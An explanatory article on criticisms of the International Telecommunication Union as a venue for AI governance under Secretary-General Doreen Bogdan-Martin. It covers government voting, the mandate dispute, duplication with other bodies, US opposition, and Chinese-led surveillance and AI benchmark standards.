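# Criticisms of the ITU under Doreen Bogdan-Martin as a venue for AI governance

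## What the ITU is and what it could do about AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. It is based in Geneva and has 194 member states. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, publishes standards for communication networks, and helps developing countries build those networks. Since 2017 it has also run AI for Good, a programme on artificial intelligence (AI). Doreen Bogdan-Martin, its Secretary-General since 2023, presents the ITU as a neutral place where every country can have a say in how AI develops. Critics object that governments control the ITU, that Chinese companies and institutions have too much influence over its standards, that its AI work duplicates the work of other bodies, and that its annual AI summit is mostly a showcase for industry. How much each objection matters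 depends on the ITU's powers.

### Origin, sectors and members

Twenty states founded the ITU in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union. Their first regulations standardised tariffs, procedures and equipment across Europe and as far as its borders with Asia and Africa, according to *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*, an official ITU history. Member countries added rules for the telephone in 1885 and for radio in 1906. The ITU joined the UN system in 1949 and is one of its 15 specialized agencies, so it has its own treaty, budget and governing bodies and does not take orders from the UN Secretary-General.

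The ITU divides its work among three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector manages the radio spectrum and satellite orbits. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector writes technical standards, called Recommendations, including some on AI. The Telecommunication Development Sector gives advice, training and technical assistance, mainly to developing countries.

Under the ITU Constitution, the organisation's basic treaty, each Member State has one vote at the conferences that make treaties and at the assemblies and study groups of the sectors, whatever its size or financial contribution. A state loses its vote while it owes two or more years of contributions. Over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations are Sector Members, by the ITU's count. They may chair meetings and take part in adopting Recommendations, so a company's engineers can work on a standard from first draft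 to approval. But Sector Members cannot vote when governments write a treaty, set the budget or choose the leadership.

### Who decides, and what a Secretary-General can do alone

The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. Member States use it to set general policy and spending limits, adopt the strategic plan and, if two-thirds of the delegations agree, amend the Constitution. They also elect the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General, the directors who run the three sectors' bureaux, and the members of the Council. The Council consists of 48 states and governs between conferences. In 2026 it approved the operational plan for 2027 and sent a draft strategic plan to that year's Plenipotentiary in Doha.

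The Secretary-General's own powers are modest. She coordinates the ITU's activities, directs its General Secretariat, prepares the material states use to draw up the strategic plan, acts as the organisation's legal representative, and answers to the Council for its administration and finances. She chairs a management committee with the deputy and the three directors, but she does not choose them because the states elect each of them separately. She cannot adopt a standard, enlarge the budget or give the ITU a new task. Only a Member State can propose a candidate for her post, and the candidate must be one of its nationals, but the Constitution forbids her to take instructions from any government while she holds it.

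Bogdan-Martin has a staff, a platform and the ability to bring people together, which give her some influence on AI, but the ITU's mandate comes from its member states. The 2022 Plenipotentiary adopted Resolution 214, which guides the ITU's AI work, and in November 2026 the 179 states at Doha set the ITU's direction for the next four years. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that they agreed to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI, to support international AI standards and best practices that make communication technologies more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. Bogdan-Martin, whose job is largely to carry out what the states decide, said afterwards that the task was now "to transform these decisions into action".

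Bogdan-Martin is an American with more than three decades in telecommunications policy. In September 2022, at the Plenipotentiary in Bucharest, she defeated Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25, according to ITU's results page; Convergencia Research put the total cast at 172. She took office on 1 January 2023 as the first woman to head the organisation. On 12 November 2026 the member states re-elected her to a second term, which runs to the end of 2030. She received 164 of 173 votes and needed 83, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). The United States had nominated her again and she ran unopposed, as Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* noted.

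That result shows little about AI, since she ran unopposed and the priorities she named after the vote began with connecting the two billion people who remain offline. It does show that she has the confidence of governments that disagree with one another about a great deal, which matters because her main means of influence is inviting others to take part.

### Four meanings of "governing AI"

People who say that the ITU does or does not "govern" AI are often talking about different activities. Some mean convening governments, companies and experts to exchange views, or setting voluntary technical standards. Others mean making binding rules, which are stronger because states owe each other compliance under international law, or enforcing rules by imposing consequences on states or companies that break them. For AI, the ITU convenes and sets voluntary standards. It makes binding rules only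 for telecommunications, chiefly radio, and its enforcement is weak even there.

The ITU has a substantial convening role in AI. It organizes the annual AI for Good summit and, with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, provides the secretariat for the UN's inter-agency group on AI. The two agencies also helped coordinate the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, which drew leaders from more than 160 countries. Convening gives the ITU some influence over who speaks and which problems get attention, but the meetings place no new obligations on participants.

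Bogdan-Martin said in her keynote at the 2025 summit, transcribed in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), that more than 150 AI-related standards had been published and over 100 were in preparation. These totals don't show how many products follow the standards. An ITU Recommendation has legal force only when a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. It can then matter a good deal, particularly in countries that lack the staff to write their own specifications.

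The ITU has stronger powers over radio. The Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds all Member States. According to the ITU, they cover more than 40 kinds of radio service, on frequencies from 8.3 kilohertz to 3,000 gigahertz. World radiocommunication conferences, normally held every three to four years, revise the text. A state that signs a revision and then stays silent for 36 months after it takes effect counts as having consented, though states may enter reservations. Governments record their stations' frequencies in a master register, which by November 2025 held 3.1 million entries for terrestrial services and 4.1 million for space services, according to the ITU's *Guardians of the airwaves* (2025).

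States probably accept this because the benefit is immediate and mutual. Radio waves cross borders, and a government that ignored the agreed frequencies would invite interference with its own aircraft, broadcasters and satellites. Even so, the Constitution leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, except that they must, so far as possible, observe some rules on distress calls and interference. States have a weaker motive of this kind to cooperate on AI. A country whose developers skip a costly safety measure may gain by it, at least for a time, and its own systems do not stop working as a result.

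The ITU has no AI counterpart to the Radio Regulations. Its Constitution lists two sets of binding regulations, one for radio and one for international telecommunications generally. On a plain reading, adding a third set for AI would require amending the Constitution, which takes a two-thirds majority and then ratification by governments. The priorities Gibson listed from Doha include no step toward such regulations.

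A dispute over Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, shows how far enforcement goes when binding rules do exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *Global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up*, Iranian authorities found unauthorised Starlink terminals operating in the country in September 2022. In 2023, after complaints elsewhere, Iran took the matter to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve elected experts interpret the radio treaty independently of their governments. Norway carried the main responsibility because it had filed the satellite system with the ITU, and the United States was an associated administration.

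ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* sets out the Board's decisions meeting by meeting. The Board concluded that an operator able to locate and switch off unauthorised terminals had to do so, and noted that Starlink had remotely disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. Norway answered that it would not require this of the operator unless the rules explicitly did. The United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. In March 2026, three years after taking up the case, the Board found Norway in breach of its obligations but acknowledged in the same decision that it had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequency assignments. It could only repeat its requests, publish the case on a web page and report the difficulty to the 2027 world radio conference.

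This is one politically charged case in which the governments dispute what the rules mean, so it does not show that states ignore the Radio Regulations in general. But it is relevant to any proposal to give the ITU authority over AI. If an experienced board with a binding treaty cannot make two wealthy governments act against one company, a treaty on AI would not by itself provide the means to enforce it.

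### Bogdan-Martin's case for the ITU

Bogdan-Martin called for a global approach to regulating AI in comments to AFP (2025), the same week that President Trump announced a low-regulation strategy for the United States. However, the role she offers for the ITU is mostly convening and standards. In her foreword to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), she described the agency's mission as providing "a neutral, global platform" for AI where everyone has "a voice and seat at the table". She told GZERO Media, in *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, that this meant all voices, "not just the loudest".

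The slogan rests on the argument that AI affects many countries that have no part in building it. Her 2025 keynote gave the example of West African smallholders who abandoned an app for diagnosing livestock. Its developers had trained it on foreign breeds, and it kept getting the diagnosis wrong. The example supports her claim that systems need local knowledge, but representation at the ITU would not have supplied the missing images of local cattle. The secretariat can reasonably claim neutrality because of the rule against taking instructions, but that rule does not bind the Member States, which make the decisions.

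Bogdan-Martin has based much of her case on two statistics, both of which need dates. In the July 2025 keynote she said that only 32 countries had "compute power", meaning the specialised chips and data centres that run AI, while more than 150 did not. She credited unnamed researchers, and the figure matches work by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, which the ITU governance report cites as a paper of 20 June 2025. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* also reported that 32 countries had specialised AI data centres and over 150 had virtually no access to the compute needed to train modern models. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gave 33 instead of 32.

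The figure was therefore only weeks old when she used it, but it is easy to misread. In an earlier paper, the same team, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, mapped the chips that public cloud companies rent out and argued that states hosting such capacity are better placed to impose their rules on AI. If the later count used a similar method, it measures which governments have commercial AI data centres in their jurisdiction. A firm in a country without one can still rent capacity abroad, under another country's laws. The figure would then be better evidence of unequal control over computing power than of a total lack of it, and unequal control is arguably more relevant to a case about governance.

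She also said in the speech that 85% of respondents to a survey of the ITU's membership had no AI policy or strategy, but this statistic is older. ITU's *AI Governance Day* shows that a speaker at the organization's 2024 governance event had already reported a figure of about 85%. It appears to come from a survey that Bogdan-Martin (2023) sent to governments with a deadline of 13 October 2023. The answers were therefore probably more than a year and a half old by the 2025 summit, and many governments were writing their first AI strategies in that period. The percentage also covers only the states that replied, which she did not mention in the GZERO interview when she said that "85% don't have an AI strategy". In a letter of November 2025, Bogdan-Martin (2025) asked members to complete a new survey by 10 January 2026. Until its results replace the old ones, the 85% is best treated as an estimate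 for late 2023.

Neither number appears in *Together for AI for Good* (Bogdan-Martin 2026), the prepared text of her keynote a year later. In it she said that 2.2 billion people were offline, down from the 2.6 billion she had cited in 2025, and that developed countries were adopting AI more than twice as fast as developing ones. She named no source for these figures in the speech. The broad claim that there is a gap between rich and poor countries does not depend on any one of them, but to make her case for the ITU she also has to show that the ITU in particular would be useful in closing that gap.

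Standards are meant to provide part of that step. In the 2026 speech she called a standard "how you take a value and build it into the way AI actually operates". Her examples were telephone numbers and the digital certificates that let computers verify each other online, both of which grew out of ITU work. AI agents, which now buy, sell and act on people's behalf, have no equivalent means of identification. She said the ITU was gathering experts from industry, governments and universities to develop one.

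Identity is a good example because it resembles problems the ITU has solved before. A telephone company adopts the common numbering plan because its customers could not otherwise receive calls from abroad. The maker of an AI agent would have a similar reason to adopt a common identifier if banks and hospitals refused to deal with agents that lacked one. Values such as fairness are harder to spread this way, because a developer can skip a costly test for bias and still sell a product that connects to everything else. A voluntary standard on fairness will probably need a government or a large customer to insist on it.

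## Government control and the dispute over the ITU's mandate

The broadest objection to the ITU as a venue for AI governance concerns who votes there. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about AI need the people who build it and the people it affects.
2. Only governments vote at the ITU.
3. The ITU is therefore the wrong place to make those decisions.

Companies and other non-state Sector Members have little influence at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference but much more in the study groups that write standards. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), Sector Members attend the conference as observers, generally do not chair meetings and get few chances to speak, though they can join ad hoc meetings and talk to delegations. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open Internet standards, is itself a Sector Member.

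Many of the companies that build AI may not be using this access. Arnaud Taddei, a security strategist at the technology company Broadcom who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, has complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. If his impression is right, the voting rules are not the main reason for the developers' absence.

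The meaning of "need" in the first premise is also unclear. Regulators need developers' knowledge, because developers know most about how their systems work and fail, but it does not follow that developers should vote. Legislatures hear from drug companies before writing drug safety laws, and few people would give the companies a vote on those laws.

The people AI affects have a better claim to a vote, and the ITU's defenders can fairly reply that Kenya's vote there counts for as much as that of the United States. In multistakeholder governance, where companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part alongside governments, anyone may be free to attend, but influence tends to go to those who can pay for staff and travel. Many poorer countries see that model as another form of Western dominance, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future*.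 They can get results in the ITU's multilateral system, where states decide. For example, MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reported that Egypt proposed a resolution on AI for the ITU's development sector, answered objections from regional groups and won consensus for it.

However, this equality is between governments. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and a government that jails its critics still votes on their behalf. Governments can also use their votes to exclude other people. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary, they rejected proposals to open discussions of Internet policy to more participants and to coordinate more closely with multistakeholder forums, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. They also rejected some new language on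 gender and digital inclusion, which led Denmark and others to issue a joint statement.

States usually try to settle these questions by consensus, which makes it hard for one country or bloc to capture the ITU. As CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters* put it in advice to Washington, "A vote of one does not win." Consensus also makes decisions slow and their wording vague. Governments adopted Resolution 214, the ITU's main text on AI, less than seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next conference that could revise it met four years later. Bogdan-Martin acknowledged the general problem when she opened that conference in Doha, asking delegates to help countries deal with technologies that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026).

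The voting argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents draw. The ITU is badly suited to decisions that must keep pace with new AI models or that depend on developers' cooperation. It is easier to defend as a place where poorer countries can say which problems they want solved, provided that someone also hears from people whose governments do not represent them.

### The 2012 treaty and the Internet Society's case

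Much of the suspicion of the ITU comes from a dispute about the Internet. In December 2012, states met in Dubai to amend the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty that covers telecommunications traffic between countries. They had not amended it since 1988. The United States had asked for minimal changes and wanted compliance with ITU Recommendations to stay voluntary, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. Opposes Changes to International Telecommunications Regulations* (2012).

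The conference instead produced a text with new provisions on network security and bulk email, and attached a non-binding resolution about the Internet. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai. The United States and most European states refused. Public Knowledge, an American digital rights group, said the countries that did not sign believed the treaty went too far into Internet governance, which they thought multistakeholder institutions handled better. As a result, some states apply the 2012 version and others are still bound by the 1988 version.

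The Internet Society argues from this history against a wider ITU mandate, mainly on the grounds that the Internet already has institutions that work. Bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the Internet's protocols, let anyone take part without a membership fee. They publish standards that anyone can read and use and that network operators adopt voluntarily. The Internet Society fears that moving control of routing and addresses to the ITU would centralise management of the Internet and could split it into incompatible parts. It also opposes a new treaty conference, which it expects would revive the division of 2012.

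Two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how the ITU reviews the treaty, as CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported. Other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the review.

The Internet Society asks for much looser limits on the ITU's work on AI. It supports ITU studies of AI if they stay within the agency's technical remit and are coordinated with work elsewhere. This difference is justified, because the case for keeping the ITU out of Internet governance depends on the institutions that would otherwise do the job, and AI has no close equivalent of them. No established body with wide participation decides what a powerful model may do or how its developer must test it. Companies and national governments make most of those decisions, so excluding the ITU would not leave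 them to an open process.

Two parts of the Internet argument do apply to AI. Governments that want to control speech could use rules on AI as well as rules on networks. Some AI standards are also close to being Internet standards. The identifiers for AI agents that Bogdan-Martin wants would probably have to work with the Internet's existing systems for names and security certificates, so the people who maintain those systems have a strong claim to take part in the work.

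The two disputes could also merge. In *Call for AI red lines*, Hill (2025) urged the ITU's expert group on the telecommunications treaty to support binding provisions on AI in international telecommunications services. Adding them to an existing treaty would probably avoid the constitutional amendment that a separate set of AI regulations would need. But the provisions would cover only one use of AI, and adopting them would require the kind of conference that divided states in 2012.

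### Duplication and division of labour

Another objection is that other bodies already do what the ITU wants to do on AI. The main ones have distinct tasks, at least officially.

| Body | Main work on AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Standards for networks and related uses, training, AI for Good | Member states, with companies taking part in standards work |
| UNESCO | Ethics, including a global recommendation from 2021 | Member states |
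| ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations | Technical and management standards, through a joint committee | National standards bodies |
| OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries | Principles for trustworthy AI, first adopted in 2019, and policy analysis | Member governments |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion of international cooperation | Nobody: it is a forum for governments and others |
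| UN scientific panel on AI | Assessment of AI's impacts and risks | 40 experts |

According to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and a second meeting is planned for New York in 2027. The Assembly established the scientific panel through the same resolution. The two bodies compete with the ITU less than one might expect from their names, because the ITU helps run both through a joint secretariat with UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies.

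Duplication is more likely in standards, because the ITU, ISO and IEC all publish them for AI. Some of this work is joint, such as a standard for compressing images with machine learning. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General counted over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. Many concern the management of telephone and data networks, where the ITU has obvious expertise. Others concern robots and smart cities, and the ITU also runs preparatory projects on food and health. The ITU has less of an advantage over other organisations in these areas, so the case for a separate effort is weaker.

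The ITU's advice to governments also overlaps with UNESCO's. In October 2025 the ITU launched a course on AI governance that covers ethics and law and has participants draft five-year national roadmaps. It also has a framework for assessing how ready a country or industry is to use AI. UNESCO has its own method for assessing countries' readiness, built around its ethics recommendation. The two assessments differ in emphasis, but a ministry with few staff could reasonably ask why it should go through both.

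The ITU replies that it coordinates this work with UNESCO. The two support an inter-agency group of more than 60 UN bodies, and the ITU compiles a directory of the UN's AI projects, which listed 729 in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier. The directory helps officials notice when two agencies are doing the same thing, but it doesn't oblige either to stop, since each answers to its own governing body. Its rapid growth gives some support to the critics. A more direct remedy is the review that Bogdan-Martin began in 2025, though its value will depend on how many activities the ITU ends. Staff assessed over 100 of the ITU's own AI activities and considered which to expand, keep or end.

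The American withdrawal from UNESCO also complicates the case for leaving AI ethics to that agency. The US government announced the withdrawal in July 2025, and it takes effect at the end of December 2026. UNESCO will lose a contributor that supplied about 8% of its budget, and it will have less access to the government with the most influence over leading AI companies. But the United States was also outside UNESCO in 2021, when 193 states adopted the ethics recommendation, so UNESCO can evidently agree on principles without it. Getting American companies to follow those principles is harder, though the recommendation was voluntary even for members.

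### What Resolution 214 allows

As part of the dispute over the ITU's mandate, two groups of Western states asked the ITU in 2022 to adopt a resolution on AI. Both wanted the resolution to set limits.

In *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), Canada and the United States proposed that the ITU study how AI can make networks more efficient and extend the connections that AI depends on. One of the proposal's four operative points was that the ITU's AI work should remain within its telecommunications mandate. The proposal also noted that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had already issued guidance on trustworthy AI. European states went further in *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), submitted through CEPT, their regional postal and telecommunications body. They wrote that AI raised social, economic and ethical issues,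 "many of which are outside the mandate of the ITU". They also wanted to instruct the Secretary-General to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere.

The resolution that states adopted, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), kept the general limit but dropped the sharper wording. The ITU is to act "within its mandate and core competencies". It may continue studies, information-sharing and training on AI related to telecommunications, and it is to foster networks on which others can deploy AI. The Secretary-General is to focus on those two tasks. The resolution omits the sentence about ethical issues and replaces the duty to avoid duplication that the Europeans had wanted with a request to look for opportunities to cooperate with other organisations, "as appropriate".

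States also left the resolution open by telling the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, for example through AI for Good. Sustainable development includes health, farming and education, so this instruction can cover projects that have little to do with telephone networks. The text neither requires nor forbids work on the regulation or ethics of AI. The instruction on sustainable development makes a course on AI governance fairly easy to justify, although it is hard to justify under the resolution's narrower passages.

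Bogdan-Martin relies on more than this resolution to answer complaints about the mandate. In her March 2026 report to the Council, she described the ITU's AI programme as "grounded in mandates adopted by Member States" through several ITU and UN resolutions. This is a strong defence of the ITU's work on the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, which the General Assembly asked the UN system to support. It is a weaker defence of the whole programme, because a mandate to support a UN forum doesn't extend to all of the ITU's other AI work.

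The United States repeatedly tried to limit the ITU to telecommunications. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), which it submitted with Australia and Canada, proposed framing the sector's AI standards as work in support of telecommunications. Its proposal for Doha went much further. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, it would have prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, removed references to shared concerns, and replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in Resolution 214 with "super intelligence". This is a critic's summary, since the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, who wrote the article a week before the conference, wanted states to maintain the resolution.

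Five other proposals to change the resolution came from the African Telecommunication Union, the European group, the Arab States, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Rutkowski called them modest. Canada had co-sponsored the American texts of 2022 and 2024, but the United States submitted this one alone. Australia, its partner in 2024, submitted a separate text. China and India agreed on a joint text despite being rivals on many other matters.

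The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the official record of what the Doha conference adopted, on 27 November 2026 but restricted them to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand the ITU's AI work, which suggests that the American attempt to shrink it largely failed. But the AI item in the list of priorities that Gibson reported does not mention governance, regulation or ethics, an omission the United States could accept.

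States probably rejected an outright ban and also declined to give the ITU an explicit role in regulation, which is roughly the same position as in the 2022 text. The resolution could still contain a restriction that does not appear in a press summary, so this reading may have to change when the Final Acts become available.

### Washington's position

The American proposal is part of a wider policy. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams' *US Opposes AI Rules*. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel the same month, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

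Yet Arielle Roth, who heads the US federal agency for telecommunications policy, backed Bogdan-Martin's re-election while promising to fight any move to make the ITU an Internet regulator, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). These positions are consistent because American companies need the ITU to coordinate satellites and radio frequencies, and Washington would rather have an experienced American in charge of that. In keeping with this approach, the United States asked for no changes to the ITU's Constitution and Convention in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) and preferred to steer the organisation through resolutions.

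This makes the American objection different in kind from the Internet Society's. The Internet Society wants decisions made where more people can take part. The United States does not want global governance of AI in any venue, so no reform of the ITU's voting rules would satisfy it. The European Union shares the Internet Society's concern, but its governments recognised the ITU's strategic importance in the Council of the EU's *Proponowane podejście UE w związku z konferencją pełnomocników Międzynarodowego Związku Telekomunikacyjnego 2026* (2026) and planned to defend multistakeholder governance within the ITU.

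The American position is awkward for Bogdan-Martin because she has called for a global approach to regulating AI, and the government that nominated her rejects one. A global agreement would achieve little without the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. According to Tech Policy Press, Tomas Lamanauskas, her deputy in her first term, has concluded that binding global frameworks for AI are out of reach.

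If Lamanauskas is right, the fear that governments will use the ITU to impose a treaty on AI is mostly misplaced for now, and the ITU's voluntary work matters more as a result. Tech Policy Press argued that when treaties are ruled out, governance is made in standards bodies. This overstates the power of voluntary standards, though some do become requirements. When they do, the people who write an ITU standard may have more influence over AI than the ministers who vote in Doha.

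## Chinese influence and the surveillance standards

Chinese companies and institutions write many of the ITU's draft standards, and critics fear that these texts will spread an authoritarian government's preferences to other countries. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (2023), a legal study of China's role at the ITU, repeats an estimate that the equipment maker Huawei alone has submitted about 2,000 proposals on subjects such as 5G, cybersecurity and AI. The estimate does not show how many were approved, and a proposal must pass several stages before it becomes a Recommendation.

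### How a proposal becomes a Recommendation

A company begins by sending a written contribution to one of the ITU's study groups, either suggesting a new standard or supplying text for one already under way. ITU's *Standards development* explains that each study group divides its subject into "Questions", each assigned to a team of experts. The team decides which standards it needs and drafts them from members' contributions. When the study group considers a draft mature, it gives its consent and the final review begins.

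Most drafts then take a fast route that the ITU introduced in 2001. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, the secretariat posts the draft for four weeks, and if no member sends more than editorial corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If members send other comments, experts revise the text and the secretariat posts it for three more weeks. A draft that still attracts comments goes back to the study group, where it fails if two or more governments oppose it.

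About 76% of fast-track drafts between 2010 and 2021 passed the four-week review with no comments, according to *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T* (Campos, 2022), a set of training slides by an ITU official.

Drafts with policy or regulatory implications are supposed to take a slower route. At least 70% of the governments that reply to a consultation must agree to let the study group decide, and a single government at the decisive meeting can then block the text. Only 4% of approved texts took this route, according to Campos's figures. A government at a study group meeting can also take a draft off the fast track by declaring that the draft has policy implications, according to a working text of the rules (ITU, 2023). The latest edition left the process unchanged (ITU, 2024).

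A large delegation therefore has much more influence early in the process than at the end. A company with staff at every meeting can supply text and editors and reintroduce failed ideas, but it cannot outvote two determined governments. Those governments must still notice the draft, work out what it would permit and send someone to oppose it.

Nobody has to check a draft standard's effect on human rights at any stage. The approval rules require participants to disclose patents that a standard may depend on, but have no similar requirement for privacy or discrimination. A critic quoted in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* said there were "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts" at ITU standards meetings. Experts outside the ITU's membership often cannot read the drafts.

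### The facial recognition dispute

The best-known case began with China Telecom's *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017). By October 2019 the ITU's multimedia study group had a draft on facial recognition in visual surveillance. ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* (2019) lists the draft as restricted to registered users. The public learned of the work on 1 December 2019, when the *Financial Times* reported on leaked documents and named China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and the camera maker Dahua among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance of cities and vehicles.

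According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the draft required systems to store facial features in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. The draft suggested that police could use the technology to examine people in public and that employers could use it to confirm attendance. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* listed another use, spotting particular people in crowds. The inclusion of race was especially alarming because China already faced accusations of using facial recognition to monitor Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

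Human rights lawyers objected that the proposals had crossed from technical specification into policy. That is a fair description of the suggested uses, because cameras from different companies may need a common image format to work together, but not a list of occasions on which police might scan a crowd. A government could also take such a list as a UN agency's approval of those uses.

The ITU generally defends its standards by pointing to the process that produces them. In a report on the standards sessions at its 2025 summit, the ITU (2025) said that this process was inclusive and transparent and that all participants' voices were heard. This does little to answer the 2019 complaint, because most of the objectors were not participants and learned what the drafts contained only through a leak.

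Governments had more success. In spring 2020 the European Commission complained that the draft had no safeguards for personal data and could not be implemented in the EU, and asked for the slower route. The United States, Canada and Australia questioned whether the ITU had a mandate for such standards, and Romania argued that ethical limits should come first.

ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* records that the draft moved to the slower approval route in March 2020. China Telecom pressed for approval again that December, at a meeting that one of its employees chaired. Twenty EU states, the European Commission, Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan disagreed. In April 2021, the study group agreed to stop work on the draft.

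Other surveillance standards did pass. ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services*, published in May 2019, covers searching video, detecting events and predicting what will happen next. A month later the ITU approved *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service*, which ZTE and China Mobile had proposed. Engadget said it reflected the design of ZTE's own product, including an option to put video monitoring on lampposts. The standard lists China's industry ministry and Egypt among its supporters. Members sent substantive comments on it, and approval came almost six months after consent.

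The campaign for surveillance standards also outlasted the facial recognition draft. In the month that the study group abandoned the draft, it received China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei's *Propose to initiate a new work item F.IVS-ISC* (2021), on intelligent surveillance cameras. But ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), which two editors of the facial recognition draft also worked on, was still unapproved six years after its registration.

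### New IP

Huawei's "New IP" proposal was more ambitious. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study a replacement for the protocols used to address and deliver data across the Internet. Huawei argued that the existing protocols were unsuited to new applications.

The EU, its member states and Britain saw no evidence for this. They wanted any new protocol to go through the Internet Engineering Task Force and feared that the Chinese design would break the Internet into locally controlled networks. About 100 Chinese participants attended a meeting on the proposal in December 2020, and Burundi spoke in favour on behalf of ten African countries. This was the largest show of support in either dispute, but every EU state, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed the proposal. The study group found no consensus and ended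 the discussion.

Both disputes began and ended before Bogdan-Martin became Secretary-General in January 2023. During the disputes, she ran the ITU's development bureau, which does not manage the standards study groups, so neither is evidence against her leadership, though both are evidence about the approval process she inherited largely intact.

### A benchmark for AI models

Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models, is a better test of the charge during Bogdan-Martin's tenure. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many other AI products. According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the project entered the work programme in June 2024 and became a Recommendation on 16 March 2025.

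Chinese experts had a leading part in work on the standard. The ITU names four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but not their employers. Wang works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute. Tech Policy Press reported in July 2026 that CAICT was also leading the effort to turn the standard into a working test system, which its backers describe as global public infrastructure. The ITU's approval record shows that the text passed exactly as posted for the four-week review, so no other member insisted on changing it.

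The standard sets requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* says that the test data include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. People or software can mark the answers. The standard's table of contents has no heading for privacy, bias or other rights issues. A companion standard on assessing models in general also covers security. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) dates that standard to December 2025.

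Tech Policy Press warned that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. For F.748.44, this warning applies mainly to "capable". Political values could still get in through the test questions, because a test of knowledge needs an answer key. If the key followed Chinese censorship, a model would lose marks for accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This danger is hypothetical, and Tech Policy Press gave no example of it. CAICT could let outsiders check for it by publishing the questions and answers.

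Like other Recommendations, F.748.44 is voluntary unless a government or buyer requires it. The ITU presents it as a way for companies to analyse their models and for users to compare products.

The ITU's benchmark also has competitors. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported on a proposed standard for testing generative AI at ISO and IEC, whose April meeting drew American, British and Chinese experts. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the United States develops its own evaluation methods through a government centre and discusses them with an international network of similar bodies. An American developer therefore has little reason to use the ITU's benchmark unless a customer asks for it.

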